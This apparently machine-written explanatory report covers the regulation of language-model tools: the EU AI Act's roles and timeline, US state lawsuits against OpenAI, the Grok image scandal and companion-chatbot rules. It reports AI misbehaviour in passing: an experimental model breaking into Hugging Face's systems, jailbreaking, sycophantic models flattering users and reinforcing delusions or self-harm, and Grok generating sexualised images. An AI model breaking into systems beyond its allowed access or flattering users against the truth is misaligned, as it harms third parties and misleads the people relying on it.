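# Regulating the risks and unintended consequences of large language models in consumer and enterprise tools

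## What is a deployed language model tool, and who is legally responsible for it?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce language by processing very large amounts of text. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, companies have put these models into chatbots, office assistants, hiring software and customer service, and more recently into programs that send email or change files on a user's behalf. Some of these products have harmed people in ways their makers did not intend, and lawmakers now require companies to look for some of these harms and reduce them. The European Union has one general statute, the AI Act of 2024, which it amended in July 2026. In the United States, the states have been the most active lawmakers. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 state bills on artificial intelligence in 2025, of which almost 150 became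 law.

Laws on language model tools place duties on particular companies for particular products. A single chat window may contain the work of three or four firms, so identifying each firm's duties requires first understanding how the product is assembled.

### From model to tool

Developers train a language model by hiding words in ordinary text and having the model predict them. When a prediction is poor, the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers, of which there are usually billions. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that the right answers come from the text itself, and that the model develops an internal representation of language that is useful for many tasks it wasn't trained on. Developers then train the model further, for instance to follow instructions or refuse certain requests. According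 to Wang and colleagues, this adapts a general-purpose model to some tasks without making it single-purpose.

To write an answer, the model computes a probability for every word or part of a word that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Suppose a customer asks a shoe shop's chatbot about returns, and the answer so far reads "You can send the shoes back within". The model might give "30" a probability of 70 percent, "14" a probability of 20 percent, and the rest to other continuations. Most products pick partly at random, in proportion to these probabilities, so about one customer in five would read "14", and the rest of the answer would build on it. This procedure does not check the answer against the shop's actual returns policy.

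A model's responses depend on the wording of a request as well as on chance. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, note that slight changes in a request produce different responses, and that a few cleverly chosen words can sometimes get around a developer's safeguards, which is known as jailbreaking. They compare these models to a Swiss army knife, whose maker cannot list every use in advance. A developer can test a model and describe its tendencies, but cannot write the kind of specification that comes with a brake or a thermometer. This is less of a problem when a company builds the model into a narrower tool. Coglianese and Crum grant that an experienced user of a legal-drafting or medical note-taking program can judge fairly well what people will do with it and how well it works.

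CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that, under the AI Act, a model is a building block that becomes part of an "AI system" once somebody combines it with other components, such as a user interface. This section calls the finished product a "tool". Its maker usually writes system instructions, which precede every conversation ("You are the support assistant of a shoe shop"). Search software may find relevant documents and add them to the model's input. A memory function stores notes from earlier conversations and adds them to later ones. Filters, which are often separate programs, block some questions or answers. The maker may also connect the model to other software and permit it to act, for example by issuing a refund, which makes the tool an agent.

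Each of these parts can fail in its own way. Even an excellent model will misstate the returns period if the search software retrieves last year's policy, and if the tool can issue refunds, an error in its text can lead to an incorrect payment. Tests of the model alone cannot find these faults.

### Misuse, malfunction and unintended consequence

Misuse is use outside the tool's purpose, often by someone who means harm, such as a fraudster who gets the shop's chatbot to write scam messages. A malfunction occurs when the tool does not work as designed, such as when it shows one customer another's order. An unintended consequence is a harm that neither the tool's provider nor the organisation using it meant to cause. Many malfunctions cause such harm, but a tool can also cause it while working as designed. For example, a chatbot tuned to close cases quickly might talk customers with poor English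 out of refunds the shop owes them.

What a company could have foreseen often matters more in law than what it intended. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act's current definitions. The "intended purpose" of a system is the use the provider has in mind, as described in its instructions, technical documents and sales material. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside that purpose which may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Where a duty extends to such misuse, a provider cannot avoid it merely by forbidding the misuse in its terms of service.

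The Act's newest ban applies the same idea. The July 2026 amendments added the ban, which applies from 2 December 2026 to certain tools that generate realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or sexual images of children. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extends the ban beyond providers whose tools have that purpose to those whose tools produce such material as a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without adequate safeguards. An image generator built for advertising can therefore be lawful or unlawful, depending on what its provider could have expected and what it did to prevent such output. An organisation that uses the tool breaks the ban only if it uses it for that purpose, not if the tool produces such images by accident.

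What counts as foreseeable also changes over time. The first report of a new kind of harm may surprise everybody, but no provider can plausibly claim surprise after the tenth. How much a provider can know before release is disputed. In *Too Dangerous to Deploy?*, Diab (2024) doubts that providers or auditors can quantify a language model's risk in advance to a reasonable degree, because people keep inventing new jailbreaks and researchers have limited means of seeing why a model produces what it does. Diab still supports regulating now, since waiting may not make the risk any clearer.

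### One support chat, four parties

Suppose an online shoe shop in the EU wants a support chat. A software vendor licenses a model from its developer, builds a support product around it and sells the product to the shop, which puts it on its website. This division of roles is common, though contracts vary. If the vendor runs the model on its own servers, the developer sees none of the conversations.

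| Party | What it controls | What it can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Training, built-in refusals, new versions of the model | Text passing through its servers, within the limits of the contract; rarely what happened to the customer |
| Software vendor | System instructions, document search, memory, filters, links to other software | Conversation logs and faults across its clients; not the training data |
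| Retailer | Policy documents, permission to give refunds, hand-over to staff, the decision to use the tool at all | Transcripts, orders and complaints; not why the model answered as it did |
| Customer | Their own messages | The answer on the screen |

If the chat tells a customer they have 60 days to return a purchase when the policy allows 30, the customer sees a confident answer and the retailer later receives an angry complaint. The vendor may investigate and find that the search software retrieved an old document. The model company may see nothing unusual. None of them has all the evidence, which is one reason lawmakers assign roles.

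*Actors*, a guide by the Austrian regulator RTR, explains the roles under the AI Act. The model company is the provider of a general-purpose model. The vendor is also a provider, which the Act calls a "downstream provider", because it built someone else's model into its own tool. The retailer is a deployer because it uses the tool under its own authority. The customer, as a private person, has no duties. But a retailer that has a chat tool developed for it and puts it into service under its own name is itself a provider, however much of the work it outsourced.

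The Act requires little for an ordinary support chat. The model company must keep technical documentation and give companies that build on its model the information they need. The vendor must design the chat so that people know they are talking to a machine, and both vendor and retailer must take some steps to train their staff. The retailer has heavier duties under other laws. Under EU data protection law, it will normally be the "controller" of its customers' data, meaning the party responsible for why and how the data are used. It must also meet its obligations to customers under consumer and contract law.

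This changes if the shop starts selling on credit and uses the chat to judge who can pay. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists credit scoring among high-risk uses, which can seriously endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, which applies to such uses from December 2027, a deployer that gives an ordinary tool a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The vendor is then no longer the provider of that system, but it must still hand over technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing.

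The vendor owes none of this help, however, if it clearly specified that its product was not to be turned into a high-risk system. A cautious vendor has good reason to put that in its standard terms, which would leave the retailer with a provider's duties but little of a provider's knowledge. A separate paragraph requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, including the supplier of the model, to agree in writing on what information and access the provider will get. The text does not make clear whether this would help a retailer whose vendor has opted out.

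Which authority supervises a tool also depends on who built the tool and the model it runs on. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Commission's AI Office alone supervises tools that run on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. If the shop had bought its chat tool directly from the model company, the AI Office would supervise it. Because the shop bought it from an independent vendor, the supervisor is normally a national authority. Some countries have been slow to create one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written around the time the amendments came into force, found that only a limited number of member states had notified the Commission of a contact point, a year after they were due to designate their authorities.

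### Five kinds of law

AI statutes are the newest kind of law that applies to these tools. The EU's AI Act covers every sector, while most American AI statutes address a single harm. Curl and Rozenshtein report that over half of US states have laws on deceptive AI-generated campaign material, Illinois has a law on discriminatory AI in hiring, and California requires developers of generative models to make watermarking possible.

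Sector rules apply to an activity whatever tool a company uses for it. A bank that uses a model to help with lending is still subject to banking law, and a hospital that uses one is still subject to medical law. Following sector rules can also satisfy or replace some of the AI Act's requirements. Banks can meet the Act's duty to monitor high-risk tools by following the governance rules of financial services law. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that AI built into machinery now falls under the EU's Machinery Regulation instead of the Act's high-risk rules.

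Data protection law applies whenever a tool handles information about identifiable people, whether in training, in conversation or in its answers. The EU's AI Act leaves the General Data Protection Regulation in force, with narrow exceptions such as one for detecting bias. California amended its privacy statute to make clear that existing protections cover personal information in an AI system's output. Consumer protection law, which forbids misleading customers, also still applies. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general enforce general bans on unfair or deceptive practices, which can cover AI tools without mentioning them.

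Liability law determines who pays after harm has happened. According to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*, the EU has had common rules on defective products since 1985 and updated them in 2024. Member states must write the new version into national law by 9 December 2026. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a firm selling an agent under its own brand is liable for injury to people even if it was not at fault, but not for money the agent loses. So if the shoe shop's chat recommended a dangerous mixture of cleaning products, an injured customer might have a claim under these rules. A customer who lost money because of the 60-day promise would have to rely on contract or consumer law.

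In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability, which it withdrew in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament demanded its return in October 2026, arguing that AI firms should be liable for harm just as the maker of an exploding phone charger is. Arba Kokalari, the centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the recent amendments, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. Her reply addresses prevention better than compensation, because fines under the Act go to public funds and an injured person still has to sue under some other law. That person would also have to find the right defendant. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a Socialist member, discusses the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the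 chain of companies.

### General-purpose tools under single-purpose rules

Much of this law assumes a product with one job. If a program only predicts whether borrowers will repay, its maker can hold back some past loans from the training data and count how often the program predicts their outcomes correctly. Wang and colleagues write that such a test is useful to a regulator because it measures the task the program is for, covers the inputs the program will receive, and can be repeated by another examiner. These conditions are harder to meet for a general-purpose model. Examiners instead use question sets about reasoning or bias, and good scores on those may be weak evidence of how the model performs in a shop, a clinic or a bank.

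Laws that define AI broadly can impose requirements that don't suit language models. Wang and colleagues cite a New Mexico bill whose definition of AI included systems that generate content, but which required disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output. That requirement makes sense for a credit score with a dozen inputs, but very little for a paragraph of generated prose. Rules aimed at the model itself have a different problem. The same model can write children's stories, draft contracts and screen tenants, with different dangers in each use. These uses mainly share technical features, such as the model's size or the computing power behind it, which are easy for regulators to measure but predict harm poorly. Wang and colleagues therefore want the law to regulate uses and their effects.

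Coglianese and Crum propose a different remedy for the same diversity. They doubt that detailed prescriptive rules can work, and they expect performance standards and after-the-fact liability to work poorly too, because regulators cannot monitor so many uses. They want the law to require developers and users to manage risks themselves, under a regulator with the staff and skill to check how they do it.

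The case for regulating uses is persuasive for harms that arise in one setting, like a biased hiring decision, but weaker for faults in the model itself. If a model tends to flatter its users at the expense of the truth (researchers call this sycophancy), every tool built on it may do the same, and the shoe shop can do little beyond rewriting its instructions or changing supplier. Some duties therefore have to fall on the model's developer, who is able to address the fault.

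### The EU AI Act and its calendar

The AI Act regulates tools by the risk of their use and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that has since been updated. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by risk. Parliament and the member states' governments added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations.

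The strictest tier of the EU AI Act prohibits nine practices, including harmful manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, social scoring, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The next tier covers high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is used in a listed area such as employment, education or credit (Annex III), or if it is part of a product already covered by EU safety law, such as a surgical robot (Annex I). Below that, tools that talk to people or generate content have transparency duties. The Act places almost no obligations on most other tools. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models. According to the European Commission, providers of the most advanced models must also notify it and assess and reduce "systemic" risks. These rules can overlap, so a recruiter's chatbot might involve a regulated model, a high-risk use and a transparency duty at once.

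The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the EU AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, most of which were due to apply on 2 August. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, with details from the Future of Privacy Forum.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, staff training duty, first eight prohibitions |
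| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; Commission enforcement against providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ninth prohibition (sexual images); marking of generated content by tools already on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
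| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems (Annex III) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems inside regulated products (Annex I) |

The lawmakers' main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act. Without standards, each provider has to work out alone what the Act's general wording requires. According to the European Parliament briefing, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026.

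The new dates also determine which tools the high-risk rules will ever cover. Orrick points out that a stand-alone system on the market before 2 December 2027 comes under the rules only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A hiring tool on sale in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years. But providers of language model tools often replace the underlying model. Under the Act, a change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it affects compliance or alters the tool's purpose. A tool that predates the rules may never have had such an assessment, so it is open to dispute whether replacing its model would bring it under the rules.

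## Which risks do regulators target, and which do they leave alone?

In July 2026, the EU adopted amendments that postponed its rules for hiring and credit tools and banned tools that make intimate images of people without their consent. Biased hiring software may well affect more people than these image tools do, yet the rules against it will apply a year later than the ban. American authorities have also been selective. They have sued chatbot companies over harm to children and false promises of safety, but have paid far less attention to slower effects such as loss of skill.

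The table lists one rule and one public enforcement case for each main class of risk. The "legal hook" is the kind of law that lets an authority act. Most of these laws predate ChatGPT.

| Risk | Usual legal hook | Example of a rule | Example of a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to minors and vulnerable users | Consumer protection, product liability, child safety statutes | Nebraska's Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act | Kentucky's suit against Character Technologies (2026) |
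| Deception and false information | Bans on unfair or deceptive practices | Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act | US Federal Trade Commission order against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer" (2025) |
| Discrimination | Employment, credit and equality law | Illinois law on discriminatory AI in hiring | US settlement with iTutorGroup, whose software rejected older applicants (2023) |
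| Privacy | Data protection law | EU General Data Protection Regulation | Italy's €5 million fine on Luka, maker of the Replika chatbot (2025) |
| Security | Duties to protect data and report leaks | Security and breach rules in the same regulation | South Korea's small fine on OpenAI over a ChatGPT data leak (2023) |
| Sexual imagery | Criminal law, platform law, AI law | EU ban in force since 2 December 2026 | EU and UK investigations of X over Grok (opened January 2026) |
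| Unsafe actions by agents | Consumer protection, negligence | EU duty on the most advanced models to reduce systemic risks | Iowa's claim against OpenAI over its testing of autonomous agents (2026) |

The cases on deception, discrimination, privacy and security ended in orders, settlements or fines. The others are accusations or investigations. The discrimination case involved a much simpler program than a language model, one that rejected applicants above a fixed age.

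### From letters to lawsuits

State attorneys general are the chief legal officers of the American states and can sue companies on the public's behalf. They began with a letter in August 2025, when a bipartisan group of 44 wrote to twelve companies about chatbots that held sexual conversations with children, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). The Iowa office added that internal Meta documents had allowed the company's assistants to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children". A second bipartisan letter in December demanded better quality control and other safeguards, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025).

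In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, which keep up a human-like relationship with a user. It ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they test these chatbots for harm to children, make money from users' engagement and enforce age limits. The Commission used its power to study an industry, which obliges companies to answer questions but not to change their products. It would have to bring a separate case to win a penalty or a redesign.

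Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026 under the state's consumer protection and data privacy laws. It accused the company, whose Character.AI service lets people talk with invented characters, of exposing children to sexual content and encouraging self-harm.

### Florida's case against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI companies and the chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants. The state wants the court to hold Altman personally liable.

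Florida chiefly alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe for teenagers and reliable for almost any task, including managing one's health, while knowing that it often gives false or dangerous answers. The state also alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter users, imitate emotion and remember personal details in order to prolong conversations, which supply training data and sell subscriptions. It blames ChatGPT for suicides, over which several families have sued privately, and for killings, including a 2025 shooting at Florida State University in which two people died. It also accuses OpenAI of collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

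Much of the factual detail comes from newspapers, published studies and complaints that families had filed in other courts. The same conversation can therefore appear in several lawsuits before any court has examined what it proves.

The complaint contains ten counts. Four rest on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. Under that law, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. One of the four counts judges unfairness by the federal children's privacy act (COPPA), although Florida says it brings no federal claim. The other six counts are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance, an old doctrine against conduct that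 harms the health or comfort of a whole community.

To win on negligence or defective design, Florida must show that OpenAI's conduct was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough for the law to assign responsibility. OpenAI can argue that a user was already ill or already planning violence. Florida can win the deception counts by showing that the advertising was likely to mislead, without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

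Florida wants the court to forbid the practices, require parental consent before OpenAI collects data from children under 13, and award damages. It also seeks civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, which includes cases where a company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The total depends heavily on how a court counts violations. Florida says that tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state use ChatGPT. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million, whereas a misleading advertisement counted once would carry a maximum of $10,000.

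### Eight more states

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Each filed in its own state's courts, but they share the same lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Texas has also sued OpenAI and Altman, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*, which brings the number of states to at least ten. The blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World counts around 80 injury and state suits against OpenAI in the United States (*8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns*, 2026). That count is unofficial and probably a little high, since the blog lists a Pennsylvania case whose linked complaint appears to concern Character.AI.

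As in Florida, the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. The states treat several of its public commitments as part of a façade, including its original non-profit status, a pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and the age rating of its app. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent and without checking which users were children.

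The October suits also address the dangers of AI agents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that an experimental model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Fifteen Republican attorneys general demanded an explanation, according to the State AG Report's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Calling for OpenAI Transparency*. The eight states now cite the break-in as evidence that OpenAI's assurances were false, and Iowa brings a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents.

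The states seek different remedies, which Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) sets out:

| State | Penalty sought per violation | Other demands |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa | Up to $40,000 | Refunds, deletion of residents' data, no new tests of advanced models until third parties have verified the safeguards |
| Nebraska | $50,000 under its design code for children's services | Compliance with duties on users' ages, parental controls and harmful features |
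| Idaho | $5,000 | No testing of advanced models outside secure environments, independent checks, reports when a system exceeds its controls |

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *'OpenAI is hurting kids'* that several states also want to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can give assurances about them. This would use a consumer protection case to control how a laboratory runs its research, which a judge may think goes well beyond a complaint about misleading parents.

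Nebraska's design code is the clearest example in these suits of a mitigation duty, a legal obligation to reduce a named risk. It regulates what a company builds. OpenAI could partly satisfy a ban on deception, which mainly restricts what a company says, by advertising more modestly without changing ChatGPT. The states try to reach the product itself with claims of unfairness and nuisance, which concern its effects as well as its marketing.

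### What OpenAI answers

OpenAI replied to Florida that it had already built protections for minors into its products. Its statement, quoted in Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026), lists parental tools and software that predicts a user's age and gives users of uncertain age the more protective version. Florida says the free version of ChatGPT has no age verification. Both can be right, because predicting a user's age from the way they write does not verify it.

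In August, after Florida's suit but before the others, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversation. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the October complaints may predate that release. West Virginia's attorney general said in October that ChatGPT had no guardrails for conversations about suicide, which is hard to reconcile with the product on sale at the time. But Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for children, found that some of the guardrails did not work as intended and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until they did.

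OpenAI also said that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). An average is a poor measure of the heaviest use, and the worst cases in the complaints involve people who talked to ChatGPT for hours. On agents, OpenAI said it was reviewing its misaligned models and had found nothing close to the July incident.

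### From the Grok images to a European ban

In late December 2025, users of the social network X found that they could reply to a woman's photograph and have Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produce a version showing her in a bikini or less. The image appeared publicly, often under her own post. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group counted pictures of people in swimwear or underwear as well as nudity, so the images vary widely in severity.

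Within weeks, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation of X on 12 January 2026, and California's attorney general followed on 14 January. On 26 January the European Commission began proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. X first limited the image function to paying users and then said it would stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothing.

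The Digital Services Act let the Commission pursue X as a platform that spread the images, but EU law offered fewer ways to act against a company that only supplied the generator. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, would have required such a tool to label its output as artificial. A label does little to help the woman in the picture, because an image can humiliate her even if everyone knows it is fake.

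When the Commission proposed its amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, before the scandal, it did not include a ban on such images. Parliament and the member states' governments added one during the negotiations, and it has applied since 2 December 2026, less than a year after the first images appeared. The ban also covers general image generators, so if Grok's users had made the same images this month, xAI would have had to show that its safeguards were adequate, though nobody yet knows how strictly authorities will interpret "adequate".

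Lawmakers moved quickly partly because a bill to amend the right statute happened to be before them already, and they only needed to insert an article. A new EU law would have taken years.

### Why some risks get chosen

Regulators depend on complaints, so they hear much sooner about harms that victims can recognize and prove. The women in the Grok images knew they had been wronged and could prove it with a screenshot. Someone rejected by a hiring tool usually never learns what the tool did.

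Chatbots also leave unusually good evidence in their transcripts. Florida can quote what ChatGPT told the accused university gunman about his pistol minutes before the shooting. The state opened a criminal investigation in April over ChatGPT's role, and OpenAI denies that it was responsible for the attack, according to Claims Journal (2026). Such transcripts make it easier to bring a dispute about causation to court, but they cannot show what the user would have done without the chatbot.

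Whether regulators already have a law they can use matters at least as much. An attorney general who relies on a general ban on deception does not have to wait for a legislature to define a chatbot. Carolino (2026) reports in *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* that Kris Kobach of Kansas gave this as a reason for suing. He said that Congress had deliberated for more than a year while people came to harm, and that state attorneys general could move quickly.

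Public attention also influences which risks regulators target, and settlement money follows that attention. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement of claims that its social networks had harmed young people, and Bernard and Hendrix see many of the same arguments in the suits against OpenAI. Lawyers who have just won with a legal theory will look for other defendants it fits. The OpenAI litigation has narrower support, however. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta, while eight sued OpenAI in October, all but one of them Republicans.

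Regulators can target a risk that lacks some of these advantages. The Hugging Face break-in harmed a company rather than children or ordinary consumers, but it made headlines, and the states could describe it as proof of a false promise. Idaho even warns of "civilizational collapse", which has not happened and which no court could trace to ChatGPT.

### The harms that rules mostly leave alone

Some possible harms of language models are spread across so many people that no one person has much to complain about. People may lose skills they hand over to a tool, or trust its answers too readily. Their writing and opinions may grow more alike. Employers may hire fewer people. The lack of rules on these harms could be because the evidence is too weak or because the law has no suitable instrument.

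Loss of skill is the best test of which risks regulators target, because Florida has put it into a lawsuit. The state cites an MIT Media Lab experiment in which researchers recorded people's brain activity as they wrote essays. Those who used a language model showed weaker connectivity between brain regions, and 83 percent of them could not recall a passage they had just written. Florida also cites a study in which students who researched a question with ChatGPT reasoned less well than students who used a search engine. In a Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft survey, which the state cites too, office workers reported thinking less critically when they used AI.

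Florida concludes from this that ChatGPT causes "cognitive decline", which goes well beyond the evidence. The MIT experiment had 54 participants, and people whose brains work less hard while a machine drafts an essay have not necessarily lost the ability to write one. The survey relied on workers' own reports of their effort. These studies give reasonable grounds to think that people learn and remember less from a task when a model does much of it. It is much less certain whether the effect lasts or extends to tasks done without the tool.

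Lawsuits have claimed cognitive harm even though the evidence for it is weak. Florida argues that OpenAI failed to warn its users of cognitive decline, and the October suits also mention harm to critical thinking. But each suit makes these claims alongside others about deaths, children and false advertising. In a suit over loss of skill alone, users would have to show what they could do before, and a judge would have to be willing to assign a monetary value to the loss.

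Regulators focus more on over-reliance where it can hurt someone other than the user. The EU's rules for high-risk systems will require providers to design them so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of their tendency to trust the output too much. For example, an applicant could lose a job because a recruiter accepted a bad recommendation. The AI Act has almost no rules for cases such as a student accepting a bad answer about history.

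No rules address the risk that language models make writing more uniform, but the evidence for it is stronger than that absence suggests. In a 2024 experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser let some writers take story ideas from a language model. Readers judged those stories more creative on average, but the stories resembled each other more than those of writers who worked alone. The tool worked as advertised and the writers were pleased, so nobody in the experiment has a claim against anyone else. A regulator could object only to the loss of variety across many satisfactory transactions, and consumer law has no concept for that.

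The same would be true of opinions if millions of people came to share a model's way of framing political questions. A legal tool might also be dangerous here, because an authority that could demand more varied opinions from a chatbot would have to decide which opinions were missing. In the United States, such a demand would face a serious free speech challenge.

Governments have tools to protect jobs but use them sparingly. American law requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, and EU law requires them to consult workers' representatives, but neither forbids replacing staff with software. Economists also find it hard to separate AI's effect on hiring from that of interest rates or a weak market. Even conclusive evidence that AI was displacing workers would not make replacing them unlawful, since most legislatures regard cheaper production as a benefit and help those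 who lose out through taxes, training and unemployment insurance.

These cases suggest that regulators neglect some harms more because they lack legal tools than because the evidence is weak. Claims of cognitive decline reached the courts because plaintiffs could rely on a duty to warn, even though the evidence of lasting harm is thin. Uniform writing has not reached the courts, although researchers have demonstrated it in an experiment. Four kinds of harm are a small sample, and evidence will matter more once judges have to rule on causation. But more studies alone are unlikely to let regulators act on these harms. Somebody would first have to create a legal duty, perhaps for schools to test what pupils can do unaided, or for large providers to give researchers the data to measure such effects.

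### Who can punish whom

Under the EU AI Act, authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for using or selling a prohibited tool. A company with a turnover of €1 billion that ignored the new ban on intimate images could therefore be fined up to €70 million. The maximum for most other breaches is €15 million or 3 percent. Data protection authorities can impose separate fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent.

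American penalties are hard to predict because they usually accumulate with each violation. They also come from many jurisdictions at once. Bernard and Hendrix point out that nine state courts will consider many of the same claims, so OpenAI could win in Iowa and lose in Idaho on nearly identical facts. A settlement may matter more than any verdict, as it did for Meta, because a company can agree to changes that a court might hesitate to order.

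Britain has no general AI statute and relies on its Online Safety Act of 2023, which Ofcom enforces with fines of up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue. Parliament wrote the Act for social networks, search engines and pornography sites, so it covers chatbots that search the web, produce pornography or let users share their creations with each other. It applied to X because Grok's pictures appeared on a social network. A chatbot that only talks privately to one person can fall outside the Act, even if the conversation is about suicide. The government announced in February 2026 that it would close this gap.

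### Washington and the states

The American lawsuits have proceeded while the federal government tries to restrain state regulation of AI, arguing that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband funds from states that kept them. The order also called for a federal statute to override conflicting state laws, with an exception for child safety.

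An executive order cannot repeal a state law, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Kobach complained in October 2026 that Congress was still deliberating. Each state AI statute therefore remains in force unless a court blocks it.

Even if a federal statute passed, the suits against OpenAI might survive largely intact. Florida relies on laws against deception, negligence and nuisance that apply to other products as well as chatbots, and it expressly makes no federal claim. A statute that overrode only state laws "on AI" would not clearly cover those laws. Congress could go further and shield AI companies from liability, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said there will be "no liability shield" for AI safety risks, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World.

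The politics of regulation do not follow party lines. Most of the attorneys general now suing OpenAI belong to the president's party. When announcing the suit, Nebraska's Mike Hilgers said the United States must win the race for artificial intelligence, but its leading laboratories still may not deceive their customers. OpenAI says it wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

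## What must a consumer chatbot do about self-harm, dependence and delusion?

Twelve American states have passed laws on companion chatbots, though some of the laws don't start until 2027. All twelve require providers to tell people that they are talking to a machine and to run a crisis protocol, a procedure for detecting and responding to signs of suicide or self-harm in a conversation. Most also add protections for minors. China goes further and bans virtual partners for anyone under 18. Legislators wrote these rules after several deaths that families blame on chatbots, often ones the person had been talking to for months.

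### How a long conversation can go wrong

A model bases each answer on the conversation so far, so its early answers shape the later ones. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his colleagues are spying on him. If the first answers treat this as plausible, later answers are more likely to assume the spying is real. A friend might get worried or tired after an hour of this, but a chatbot will carry on at any time of night unless its developer has trained it to change course.

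Sycophancy makes this worse. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to like agreement. Myra Cheng and colleagues found in 2025 that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than other people did. In their experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to reconcile, yet they rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. The participants were discussing ordinary quarrels rather than delusions, but a provider that tunes its chatbot to please people can make it more sycophantic by accident, as OpenAI did with a ChatGPT update that it withdrew in April 2025.

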